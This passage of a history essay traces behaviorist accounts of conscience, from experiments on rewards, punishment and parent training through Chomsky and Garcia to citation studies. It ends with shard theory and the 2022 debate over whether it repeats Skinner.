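An effect of −0.39 means that about 65 percent of the people who got a tangible reward would spend less time on the activity afterward than the average person who got none. This loss of interest is far from total, but it is hard to call minimal. The near-zero effect of unexpected rewards fits the nursery-school result from fifty years earlier. Effects on how interesting people said the activity was were weaker and mostly not significant, which is puzzling if the rewards had changed how much they liked it. These experiments mainly involve puzzles,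 games and drawing, and the evidence on kindness consists of a handful of small studies.

### Why did I do that?

Psychologists usually explain the lost interest with an attribution account, which is based on how people explain their own behavior. A boy who helps his sister without being asked has no obvious outside reason for it, so he concludes that he likes helping. If his father had promised him a dollar, he would conclude that he helped for the dollar, and would see no reason to help the next time without one. A surprise prize does no harm because it can't have been the reason for something he has already done.

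The same account applies to discipline. A boy who leaves the truck alone after a severe threat can attribute his restraint to the threat, whereas a boy who was mildly reproved and given a reason is left to suppose that he didn't want to break it. This would help to explain why Parke's boys resisted temptation better when they had heard a reason.

That explanation is hard to apply to twenty-month-olds, because few psychologists would credit a toddler with reflecting on his own motives. Warneken and Tomasello suggest more simply that a child who gets cubes for helping comes to treat helping as a means of getting cubes. A learning theorist could readily accept that version.

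Joan Grusec and Erica Redler produced better evidence for self-explanation in 1980. They got eight-year-olds to give some of their winnings from a game to poor children. An adult then told some of them that giving had been a nice thing to do, and told others that they were the kind of person who likes to help whenever they can. The two remarks were about equally good at getting the children to keep giving away winnings. But when the children later had a chance to be generous in a different way, those who had been told they were helpful people were more generous. Neither remark carried over well to new situations with five-year-olds, while both did with ten-year-olds.

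The age pattern makes sense if a child must think of himself as having a lasting character before a remark about it can guide him. Ten-year-olds could perhaps infer from praise for an act that their character was being praised too. Skinner's followers can reasonably reply that "you like to help" covers a much wider class of acts than "it was nice to give those away", so it should generalize further. But a five-year-old hears the same words, so this reply depends on what he understands by them.

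Praise for character also has a drawback. In 2014, Christopher Bryan and colleagues found that children aged three to six helped more after an adult had talked about "being a helper" than about "helping". Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later found that the label could backfire when children tried to help and failed, since they could take the failure as a sign that they were not helpers.

Richard Dienstbier applied the same reasoning to fear, and came closest to reconciling Mowrer with his critics. He accepted that a child who has often been punished feels sudden distress when tempted, but argued that what the child does next depends on how he explains that distress. If he thinks he feels bad because he is doing something wrong, the feeling will restrain him anywhere, but if he thinks he is afraid of getting caught, he can relieve it by checking that nobody is around.

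Dienstbier and Pamela Munter tested this in 1971 by giving college students a chance to cheat on a test. All of the students took a fake pill. The experimenters told some that it would make their hearts pound, and others that it might make them yawn. About half of those told to expect a pounding heart cheated, compared with about a quarter of the others. Both groups presumably felt much the same dread when tempted to cheat, but the first group could attribute it to the pill.

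He later gave second-graders the dull job of watching a toy and arranged for the job to go wrong. He told some that they felt bad because they had not done what they should, and others that they felt bad because he had found out. When they got the job again and thought that no one could check on them, the first group did it more faithfully. A stimulus-response theorist could say that his words had attached the children's fear to different cues, and that one of these, being found out, was absent the second time. That explanation is probably true, but it means that a sentence spoken after the event, to a child who is already upset, can determine which cue the fear attaches to. In Mowrer's theory, timing determined this.

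### What parents can change

Meanwhile, other behaviorists had turned from debating conscience to working with families whose children hit, stole and screamed. Gerald Patterson, at the Oregon Social Learning Center, observed such families at home and described how negative reinforcement trapped parents and children. For example, a mother tells her son to give back a truck, he screams, and she drops the demand. Escaping the demand reinforces his screaming, and the quiet that follows reinforces her giving in, so over many such exchanges they train each other to behave worse.

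Patterson took his remedy directly from operant laboratory research. Parents learn to notice and praise the behavior they want, to give few and clear instructions, and to follow every act of disobedience with a mild, dull consequence, such as a few minutes alone on a chair. Consistency matters because intermittent reinforcement makes behavior persist. If a mother gives in to one tantrum in five, her son learns to keep going through the other four.

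Researchers can assign parents to these programs at random, which they could not do in the studies of homes. If children's behavior improves in the trained families and not in the others, difficult temperaments can't be the reason. Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues pooled 77 evaluations in 2008 and found that trained parents' children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation better on measures of aggression and defiance. Programs worked better when they taught parents to respond consistently, use time-outs, and enjoy their children's company, and when parents practiced with their own child. In 2019, Patty Leijten and colleagues compared the contents of programs across 154 randomized trials and found that those teaching praise and natural or logical consequences tended to have larger effects.

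The success of sticker charts is consistent with the experiments on rewards because the children differ. Lepper's children already loved drawing and Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers were already eager to help, so a prize could reduce their motivation. A boy who has not willingly given back a truck in a year has little motivation to lose.

Most of the trials measured disruptive behavior at home, often using reports from parents who knew they had been trained, so they provide little evidence of how children behave when alone. The best exception is Patterson and Marion Forgatch's trial with 238 recently separated mothers in Oregon and their sons, who were then about six to ten. Nine years later, the sons of mothers who had received the training had fewer arrests than the other sons. The researchers traced much of the benefit to better parenting and to the peers the boys spent time with as they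 grew up.

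## Why psychologists turned away from reinforcement accounts

Patterson's parent training came directly from operant research, and it worked. But by the time he tested it on separated mothers, few psychologists who studied children still used reinforcement to explain conscience. One explanation is that behaviorism had failed to explain subjects other than morality, such as language and animals' inborn tendencies. Another is that it had failed to explain conscience in children. A third is that psychologists left behaviorism because of computers, research money and dislike of Skinner, whether or not he was right.

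### Chomsky on paintings and robbers

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with principles he had drawn from experiments on rats and pigeons. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" had fairly clear meanings when an animal pressed a lever in a box, but objected that they lost this clarity when Skinner applied them to people talking.

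Skinner thought that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could attribute each remark to a different property, but he could identify that property only after hearing the remark, so he couldn't use it to predict what the person would say.

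Chomsky had a stronger objection to Skinner's use of "reinforcement." He accepted Skinner's definition for studying how often to feed a rat. But Skinner also wrote that an artist is reinforced by the effect of his work on other people, and a writer by readers who may live centuries later. The reinforcer could apparently be something a person only imagined or hoped for. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants or likes Y.

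This argument applies to Skinner's account of morality. Suppose a boy gives his sister a truck and nobody praises him. A follower of Skinner can say that sharing has become reinforcing, but unless he can identify the reinforcer without looking at whether the boy shares, he has said only that the boy likes to share. Or suppose the boy won't take a truck, a coin or a neighbor's exam answers. Skinner's follower can say that all three belong to someone else, but he found that common property by looking at what the boy refused to take.

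Chomsky also made fun of Skinner's account of threats, in which people comply because complying has ended similar threats before. He said that on this account nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" unless they had already been killed. The joke is a little unfair, since Skinner could say that people generalize from milder threats, although a new threat usually resembles an old one in the meaning of its words.

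Behaviorists took eleven years to publish a full reply to Chomsky. In 1970 Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that Skinner's claim that speech obeys the same laws as other behavior was a hypothesis, and that Chomsky had presented no evidence against it. His complaint that Chomsky had also attacked views Skinner didn't hold was partly fair. Chomsky had cited rats that learned a maze without food, and monkeys that kept solving problems for a thirty-second look out of a window. These results count against Hull's view that learning requires the reduction of a drive, and Chomsky himself noted that Skinner rejected that view.

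MacCorquodale answered the painting example by arguing that several causes act on a speaker at once, including the listener and the question just asked, so different remarks about the same painting are to be expected. An experimenter could vary these causes and see which remarks follow. His colleague Paul Meehl had already proposed a way to keep reinforcement from being circular in 1950. If candy strengthens one act, researchers can predict that it will strengthen others and then test that prediction.

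These replies successfully defend the concept of reinforcement when someone has checked what reinforces the behavior. Chomsky's objection therefore fails against experiments like Betty Hart's, in which adults alternately gave and withheld praise for a preschooler's cooperation. But it remains a strong objection to Skinner's explanation of the boy who shares without being asked, because nobody has checked what reinforces his sharing.

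### Miserly raccoons and sweet water

Chomsky's examples were about people, but two of Skinner's former students, Keller and Marian Breland, found that reinforcement could fail with animals too. They trained animals for zoos, television commercials and store displays, and had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species when they published their failures. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described a raccoon that they rewarded with food for dropping coins into a metal box. The raccoon dropped in one coin with some reluctance, but when they required two, it spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing and dipping got worse even though they earned the raccoon no food.

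The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and the pigs did it eagerly for weeks. Then they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier only strengthened the misbehavior.

They called this "instinctive drift", because each animal had drifted toward what its species naturally does to get food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and pigs root. The Brelands concluded that behaviorists had been wrong to assume that an animal arrives as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be conditioned to any stimulus about equally well. They still used conditioning for a living. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*,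 she recalled that Skinner at first thought they were abandoning the field, but that they "made up with him."

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested the last of these assumptions in 1966. They gave rats saccharin-flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They then made some rats sick with radiation or lithium and shocked the feet of others. When they tested the taste and the light-and-noise separately, the sick rats avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Differences in the strength of the cues or punishments can't explain this reversal, so rats seem to learn some connections much more readily than others.

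Garcia had great difficulty publishing his findings. In *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski attributes the resistance to behaviorists' attachment to their theory, and quotes one investigator who called the findings no more likely than "birdshit in a cuckoo clock". Garcia (1981) recalled a reviewer who objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as reinforcement, an objection that also applied to shock.

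Some of the complaints had merit. Domjan (2015) writes in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that Garcia and Koelling's 1966 experiment had no control groups, so illness might have made rats wary of tastes in general. In 1981, Domjan and Van Miller gave rats both illness and shock on different days, but paired only one of them with the cue. After a single pairing, the rats still connected taste with illness and light with shock, so Garcia had been right.

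Conditioning theories of conscience required children to learn to fear all forbidden acts about equally easily, even acts as different as hitting, lying and standing on the sofa. Martin Seligman, who drew on Garcia's work in the early 1970s, suggested instead that people are prepared to learn some fears more quickly than others. That might explain why Watson made Albert fear a rat in seven pairings, while Elsie Bregman could not make infants fear wooden and cloth objects. By the same reasoning, a child might learn more easily from a victim's tears than from a teacher's frown, which would help explain why small children treat hitting as worse than breaking a rule about snack time.

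Garcia also found that rats would avoid a taste they had encountered hours before becoming ill, although learning theorists had thought that the gap must be very short. This doesn't show that parents can delay punishment and still expect it to work, because Domjan notes that nobody has found learning over delays of four to six hours in other situations. A boy who steals candy at noon and is sick at three will probably develop an aversion to the candy rather than to stealing.

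None of this refuted conditioning, since Garcia's rats were conditioned by any definition, but psychologists changed their account of what an animal learns. In 1988 Robert Rescorla described conditioning as learning how events are related, which lets the animal represent its surroundings. He had shown twenty years earlier that rats learn little fear of a tone if shocks are just as likely without it, however often the two occur together. So if a mother slaps her son as often for nothing as for touching the truck, he should learn very little about trucks. This is a better theory than Watson's, but it gives the boy an expectation about the world, and Watson had wanted psychologists to stop talking about expectations.

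### What had gone wrong with children

Conditioning accounts of conscience also had problems. They predicted the effects of early and severe punishment, but couldn't explain why timing and severity mattered less when adults gave the child a reason. Children disciplined by force at home tended to have weaker consciences, children copied acts that nobody had rewarded, and promising them a prize for something they already liked doing could reduce their interest in it. Kohlberg's theory had serious problems too, but it at least dealt with the reasons children gave for their moral judgments, including some that nobody seemed to have taught them.

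### Computers, grants and Skinner's reputation

Psychologists also had new research to pursue. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written a computer program that proved theorems in logic, using goals, a memory and rules for choosing its next step. Behaviorists had distrusted inner causes because nobody could observe them, but this program ran on a physical machine, and anyone could inspect the inner causes of what it did.

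Funding followed the growing interest in cognition. The Carnegie Corporation supported the Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller and Jerome Bruner opened in 1960 at Harvard, where Skinner also worked. The Sloan Foundation later spent millions on cognitive science. A graduate student choosing a subject in 1970 could find grants, equipment and new questions in cognitive psychology.

Skinner's politics probably also turned psychologists away from reinforcement accounts. *Time* put him on its cover in 1971 with the line "We can't afford freedom", and many readers of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* thought he opposed both. In 1974 the federal agency that funded local law enforcement stopped paying for behavior modification programs, after reports of coercive treatment in prisons. Kohlberg, by contrast, was praising people who defied authority on principle while students were protesting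 against the Vietnam War. This probably influenced young psychologists' preference between the two men, but it is hard to measure how much.

### Three hundred thousand articles

In the usual account, behaviorism prevailed in American psychology until Chomsky and the computer displaced it around 1960. Mills reports that historians agree behaviorism was the dominant force in creating modern American psychology. Researchers at Tilburg University tested this account by counting citations.

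Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, analyzed 119,278 psychology articles from 1920 to 1970. For each decade, they took the 200 or so most-cited authors and measured how often the same articles cited each pair, relative to chance. Software then grouped authors who were often cited together into clusters. The researchers did not have to define a behaviorist, because the clusters reflect whose work psychologists of the time treated as similar.

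Psychologists who measured intelligence and personality formed a larger cluster in every decade than the one that included Watson, Hull, Tolman and Skinner. The latter received 19 percent of the citations in the 1920s and between 27 and 30 percent in each later decade, and those figures include some Gestalt psychologists and critics who were grouped with it. Freud was the most-cited author from the 1930s on. Skinner, whom Chomsky had criticized, was not among the five most-cited authors in his own cluster even in the 1960s, and other psychologists cited him less than Hull or Kenneth Spence.

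Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, extended the method to 332,498 articles published between 1946 and 1990. Their maps included anywhere from the 200 most-cited authors to about 12,800, so the table gives ranges.

| Years | Citations to behaviorist clusters | Citations to cognitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | None yet |
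| 1951–55 | 18–31% | None yet |
| 1956–60 | 15–37% | None yet |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

The high figure for the early 1960s is misleading, because that cluster still included Miller, Bruner and other founders of cognitive psychology, many of whom had started out doing behaviorist work. But behaviorism kept about a fifth of the citations until the mid-1970s, so it clearly didn't collapse after Chomsky's review or Garcia's experiments on rats. At first, cognitive psychology gained share mostly from psychoanalysis and mental testing.

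Behaviorism seems to have declined more because it failed to recruit new researchers than because existing ones converted en masse. In the early 1960s the leading cognitive psychologists were no younger than the leading behaviorists. By the late 1960s their median age was about 43, while the behaviorists' was 51 or 52. Prominent researchers also left the field before ordinary ones did. In the late 1980s behaviorists no longer formed a separate cluster among the 200 most-cited authors, but they still made up 9 percent of the largest map.

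Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. They lag behind opinion, and people cite work they disagree with, though Engelen and colleagues mention a study of immunology in which only 2.4 percent of citations were negative. The databases also leave out citations in books. Braat and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the usual story, and they consider "dominance" too vague to settle by counting. They found that behaviorist terms such as "reinforcement" became more common in titles through the 1950s, while behaviorists' share of citations stayed level. Mills thinks that American psychologists learn, mostly without noticing, to think like behaviorists from their first undergraduate courses. If he is right, behaviorism may have governed how psychologists ran experiments even when most of them were citing non-behaviorists.

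These counts cover all of psychology, so they can't show when researchers who study conscience changed their views. The learning theorists' own publications are better evidence. By 1968 Aronfreed was arguing that anxiety becomes attached to children's intentions, and by 1971 Bandura was explaining imitation by stored images and words. Behaviorists were still getting a steady share of citations, so Aronfreed and Bandura weren't following a general retreat. They more likely changed their theories because of their results with children, and Chomsky and the computer had made it less embarrassing to include thoughts in a theory. Money and politics better explain why so few students later took up behaviorism.

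By then children's reasoning had become a large subject in psychology. Piaget was the most cited author in the cognitive cluster in nine of the twelve maps covering 1976 to 1990. Kohlberg was among the leaders of a separate developmental cluster in the late 1980s.

### Behavior analysts return to morality

Behaviorists who followed Skinner, now usually called behavior analysts, continued to study moral development. In the 1990s Jacob Gewirtz and Martha Peláez-Nogueras argued that psychologists should explain moral acts and moral reasoning separately, since different consequences may maintain each. A boy may get praise at school for saying that cheating is wrong and better grades for cheating. This could explain why children who condemn cheating still cheat. They also suggested that stages like Kohlberg's could result from orderly changes in what adults expect and reward as a child grows.

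Babies often look at their mother's face before touching something strange, and many psychologists thought that they understood her expression. Peláez, Javier Virues-Ortega and Gewirtz reported in 2012 that they had trained eleven babies of four and five months. When a mother looked joyful, reaching for a hidden object brought something pleasant, and when she looked fearful, it brought something unpleasant. All eleven learned to reach or hold back according to her face. So a disapproving look could come to influence a child through conditioning. But the babies stopped responding to the difference between the expressions when the consequences stopped, and a conscience has to keep working without such consequences.

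Rules offer behavior analysts a better chance of explaining why good conduct lasts. In a 1981 experiment, Eliot Shimoff and colleagues had students earn points by pressing a key slowly, then dropped the speed requirement without telling them. Students who had discovered the slow pace by trial and error tended to speed up, while those who had learned it from instructions tended to keep to it. A boy might similarly keep following a rule about trucks after his mother has stopped enforcing it.

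Steven Hayes, Elizabeth Gifford and Gregory Hayes applied this research to morality in 1998 and distinguished three ways to follow a rule. In pliance, the boy leaves the truck alone because people reward him for doing as he is told. In tracking, he does so because the rule has proved a good guide to what happens, as when trucks he was told were fragile did break. In augmenting, the words change how much a consequence matters to him. If his father says that leaving the truck alone is what a good brother does, his sister's relief may become more rewarding to him.

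Hayes and his colleagues arranged these in rough developmental order and added a later set in which the child cares about how other people follow rules. Like Kohlberg's, the sequence starts with obedience and ends with concern for a community's values. They explained the order by what a child must first learn to do with language, which can be tested by experiment in a way that "the child constructs a new stage" cannot. However, they mostly compared the sequence with other people's findings and did not train children through it.

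Behaviorists also needed to explain how a child acts on a sentence he has never heard. Their answer builds on a study published in 1971, in which Murray Sidman taught a boy with a severe intellectual disability to match spoken words to printed ones. The boy could already match spoken words to pictures, and he then matched the printed words to the pictures without training. Hayes argued that children learn to derive relations like this through practice with many examples. If a boy knows that glass things are fragile and that fragile things are not for touching, he can leave a glass bird alone the first time he sees one.

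This answers the objection that conditioned fear spreads only to things that look alike, but it also means accepting a good deal of Chomsky's argument. Most animals fail Sidman's kind of test despite long training, so children apparently have some capacity that pigeons lack. Behavior analysts still disagree about whether reinforcement creates the ability to derive relations or only provides material for an existing ability.

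### What is left of behaviorism

Behavior analysis now makes up a small share of academic psychology. Zagaria and Lombardi (2024), in *A new perspective on trends in psychology*, searched journal records for words such as "reinforcement", "conditioning" and "Skinner". About 10 percent of articles in peer-reviewed psychology journals matched in 1979, and almost none did in 2020. In the highest-impact journals, the share fell from between 10 and 20 percent in the 1980s to less than 5 percent.

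In a 2022 study, Singer found that behaviorism was rising, though less than cognitive psychology. The two results are compatible because Singer counted citations to a few leading journals, which can grow while the rest of psychology grows much faster. Keywords also miss articles that use behavioral methods without behaviorist vocabulary, as many articles on training parents do.

Behavior analysis has grown into a large profession. Skinner (1990), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, listed behavior therapy, help for autistic people and solutions to management problems among the uses of his early work. By early 2025 the main American certifying board had more than 70,000 certified behavior analysts. Most of them worked with autistic people, which is still where most of the field's jobs are in 2026. Some autistic adults who went through this therapy object that therapists rewarded them for hiding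 distress and doing as they were told. Many practitioners have responded by giving clients more say in which behavior to change.

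## Shard theory and the charge that it is behaviorism again, 2022 to 2026

While behavior analysts were moving into clinics and schools, other researchers studied reinforcement as a computational problem. They wanted to know how an animal or a program could use occasional rewards to work out which actions to repeat. Shard theory grew out of this research, which is partly why some readers suspected that it repeated Skinner's ideas.

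### Learning from surprise

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from an event in proportion to how much it surprises them. Researchers now call the surprise a reward prediction error, meaning the reward a learner gets minus the reward it expected. The learner then corrects its expectation by a fraction of the error:

*new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)*

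Suppose a monkey expects 4 drops of juice when a light comes on and gets 10. The error is 6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 its expectation rises to 4.6 (4 + 0.1 × 6). If no juice comes the next time, the error is −4.6 and the expectation falls to 4.14. Once the monkey expects 10 drops, getting 10 no longer changes its expectation.

This explains a result that puzzled anyone who judged learning by the number of pairings, as Watson had with Albert. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then played the noise and turned on a light together before the shock. The rats learned very little about the light, because the noise had already led them to expect the shock.

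In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule so that a learner could also be surprised by a change in what it expects. Value then passes backward from a reward to its early signs. Wolfram Schultz found something similar in monkeys' brains, where cells that release dopamine fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After a light had repeatedly preceded the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to come. The same process could make "good boy" rewarding to a child, which Skinner had supposed but could not explain.

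A model-free learner keeps a running value for each action in each situation, which amounts to a habit. A model-based learner records what leads to what, and works out an action's value when it has to choose. Gwern, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gives a simple test for telling them apart. If someone tells you that he has moved your cheese, you can go straight to the new place, but a creature with only habits must first visit the old place a few times and find nothing.

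Gwern's example of such a creature is a mouse, which somewhat underrates rodents. In the early 1980s Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets sicken them. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed less than before, so they evidently knew that pressing had produced the pellets. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing, which shows that the same kind of animal can plan early in training and act from habit later.

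In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used this difference to explain a puzzle in moral judgment. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. Far fewer would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though one person dies either way. Cushman argued that a model-based process compares the outcomes and favors saving the five, while a model-free process attaches a bad value to pushing people because pushing, unlike flipping switches, has usually turned out badly.

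He and his colleagues had already shown that people react physically to performing pretend acts of harm. When volunteers pretended to shoot an experimenter with a disabled gun, or smashed a fake hand with a hammer, their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who watched the same acts. The volunteers knew that nothing bad would happen, so a calculation of outcomes can't easily explain the reaction. It resembles the conditioned fear that Mowrer described. But few of the volunteers can have been punished for shooting anyone, so the aversion must have spread from milder acts, come from watching others, or been partly inborn.

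### The baby and the juice pouch

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), approached the same mathematics with a different question. They thought their field had neglected humans, the one example of reinforcement producing creatures that care about others. In a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described shard theory as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

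"The Shard Theory of Human Values" (2022) makes three assumptions about the brain. The cortex starts out nearly blank, and almost everything in it is learned. It learns to predict what it will sense next, which requires no reward and gradually builds a model of the world. It also learns by reinforcement, using reward circuits that the genes specify. The first assumption is the most open to dispute. It is also important to the theory, because it implies that genes can connect a sweet taste to a reward circuit but can't make a baby value juice. The baby has no concept of juice yet, and each brain will store that concept differently.

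Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who learns to want juice:

1. The baby flails at a juice pouch, gets the straw into his mouth and tastes sugar. His reward circuitry responds to the taste.
2. Credit assignment, the process by which a learning system decides which of its computations led to a reward, strengthens whatever had just helped. That includes the computation that moved his arm when the pouch was in front of him.
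3. The next time he sees a pouch, he is more likely to reach for it. Other sips strengthen other responses, such as turning around when the pouch is behind him.
4. Meanwhile he is learning to predict what he will see, and he finds out that pouches still exist when they are out of sight.
5. When thinking about where the juice is helps him to get it, credit assignment strengthens that thought as well. Eventually he can plan a trip to the kitchen.

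Turner and Pope call a baby's learned tendency to seek juice a "juice shard." A shard is a set of influences on decisions, built by similar past rewards and triggered by certain situations. The first steps in their account fit Skinner's theory, but by the last step the baby is using a model of the world that reward did not build.

A person has many shards but can carry out only one plan at a time, and Turner and Pope describe the choice between plans as bidding. Each shard adds support to the plans that the person's model of the world predicts will lead to what the shard formed around, and it may count against the rest. The table uses invented figures for a toddler who is sitting on his mother's lap while the juice is in the kitchen. The last plan is far beyond a toddler, but an adult could think of it.

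| Plan | Bid from the juice shard | Bid from the shard for his mother's company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and drink juice alone | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Stay on his mother's lap | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stimulate the reward circuit directly, with no juice and no mother | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The toddler stays where he is. If his sister walks past with a pouch, seeing it might double the juice shard's bid to 10, and the trip to the kitchen would win by 7 to 4, even though his tastes have not changed.

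The last plan gets no support even if it would produce more reward than either of the others. Turner thinks most people get this wrong, and *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains it with the example of eating pizza. A man out with his friends takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that got him there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". He wasn't thinking about his reward circuitry, so no thought about reward grows stronger. A man who was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could gradually come to care about reward for its own sake, but Turner regards him as the exception.

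Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that a learner must want it. He compared the usual view to supposing that a robot rewarded for picking up trash in a blue room must end up wanting blue walls. The walls were also present every time, but nobody expects the robot to become obsessed with them.

The philosopher Peter Singer asked in 1972 why people who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them won't donate a similar sum to save a child abroad. Turner and Pope use shard theory to answer that most people's concern for others formed around people they could see and hear. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley center where Turner was then working, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell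 a joke. A drowning child a few feet away resembles those occasions far more than a line in a charity's appeal does. The same reasoning appears on Turner's website, TurnTrout, in the example of a friend called Bill, whom you are likely to care about more while you can see him.

Shard theory explains these facts neatly, but they were already well known and have several other explanations. The person on the bank may be the only one who can help, can see at once whether he has succeeded, and may have inherited a strong reaction to a child's distress. Shard theory also makes a prediction that these explanations don't. Someone who grew up helping mostly distant people, perhaps by looking after relatives through phone calls and money transfers, should show a smaller gap between their responses to a near child and a distant one. Comparing people with such childhoods to their neighbors would be a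 fair test.

### Reinventing behaviorism

Beren Millidge, who had worked on both reinforcement learning and the neuroscience of decision-making, made the charge of behaviorism in December 2022, in a footnote to his post *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*. Millidge (2022) wrote that much of shard theory, and of model-free reinforcement learning in general, looked to him like "people reinventing behaviourism". He joked that the difference was that they were now building agents that behaviorism correctly describes.

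In the good-humored footnote, Millidge reasoned that in behaviorist accounts, animals show conditioned behaviors that were associated with reward in the past, and never try to maximize reward. He understood a shard to be a stored behavior of this kind, and suggested running some of Pavlov's experiments on artificial agents.

The charge is right about where shards come from. Turner's essay on reward advises researchers to think of agents as "executing behaviors downstream of past reinforcement", which Skinner could have agreed with. Skinner's definition of a reinforcer doesn't require anyone to want it either, so the idea that reward shapes a creature without being its goal is older than Turner's essay suggests. It was still new to many people in machine learning. Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, says he once believed the opposite himself.

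In the body of the post, Millidge asked the harder question of why reward should build separate shards at all. A network could form several loosely connected parts that each produce one kind of rewarded behavior and compete to control what it does. But each reward might equally well adjust the whole network a little, leaving a tangle with no distinct parts. He thought the evidence from other kinds of network was mixed, since image-recognition networks looked tangled and language models somewhat less so. Almost nobody had looked inside a large network trained by policy gradients, which use reward to directly adjust how likely the network is to take each action.

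The following year, Turner and several colleagues studied the inner workings of a small neural network. Other researchers had trained it to move a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. By changing the network's internal activity while it ran, Turner's group could make the mouse ignore the cheese or draw it toward places without any. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner calls his team's later experiments strong evidence that such systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate.

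The maze results show more than a list of stimuli and responses, because the experimenters found activity that tracked the position of the cheese and influenced where the mouse went. They are weaker evidence about values, because a mouse with two destinations in a maze is much simpler than a person who has friends and plans trips to the kitchen.

### The stove and the bicycle

Turner replied to the footnote on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place. His reply included some earlier notes in which he had written, "After reading a few minutes about it, behaviorism seems obviously false." This was candid, but a few minutes of reading is not enough to assess half a century of psychology.

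Turner objected that behaviorists treat the outward act as the thing that reward and punishment change. On their account, if a man puts his hand on a hot stove, the burn makes him less likely to do it again. Turner thought that the heat sets off sensory neurons, these lead to a punishment signal, and credit assignment then works on whatever the man was thinking and deciding at that moment. Normally those thoughts would be about the stove. But if someone had somehow convinced him that he was getting on a bicycle, the burn would leave him averse to bicycles and no warier of stoves.

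Nobody has tried the bicycle example on anyone, so it illustrates Turner's view without testing it. It distinguishes him from Watson, whose theory gave no role to what a person believes he is doing, but not from every behaviorist. Aronfreed's revision of Mowrer's theory, in which anxiety becomes attached to a child's mental picture of an act, is similar to the bicycle example and is supported by an experiment. Turner also wrote that objects are not reinforcers in themselves, and Skinner had made the same point about candy.

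Another commenter answered that Turner's description fitted only some behaviorists, and gave the example of Karen Pryor, an animal trainer whose book *Don't Shoot the Dog* draws openly on behaviorist research. Pryor writes that after learning three or four cued behaviors, most animals seem to grasp that certain events are signals, each calling for a different behavior, and they then learn much faster. She once filmed an Arabian mare whose trainer clicked and gave her grain for pricking up her ears. The mare seemed to know that the click had something to do with her ears, but not what. She turned them one at a time, reversed them, flopped them sideways like a rabbit's, and finally pointed both forward. At Sea Life Park in Hawaii, trainers rewarded two dolphins only for behaviors that had never been rewarded before, and the dolphins soon began inventing new ones.

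Pryor's examples show that a working behaviorist can pay close attention to what an animal has understood, but not that behaviorist theory explains the understanding. Reinforcing a dolphin for doing "something new" works only if the dolphin can keep track of what it has already done, and Pryor takes that ability for granted. Turner's reply was therefore unfair to behaviorists as trainers, but it pointed to a weakness in their theory.

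His notes also mention radical behaviorism, Skinner's version, which counts thoughts as behavior. He granted that this was closer to his own view but objected that a thought must be made of smaller thoughts, and he wished the radical behaviorists had known about reward circuitry and credit assignment. Skinner could have accepted most of this as extra detail and replied that the burn had punished the man's private behavior of "riding a bicycle".

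Shard theory and behaviorism disagree about whether thoughts and feelings can explain behavior. ABAI's *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (2025), a post from the main international association of behavior analysts, still agrees with Skinner that a feeling such as love doesn't count as a cause of other things a person does. In shard theory, a person's love for a friend is a cause once it has formed. It influences which plans he considers and carries out, and therefore which thoughts are present for the next reward to strengthen. A researcher who knew only his history of rewards would have to work out his shards before predicting how the next reward would affect him.

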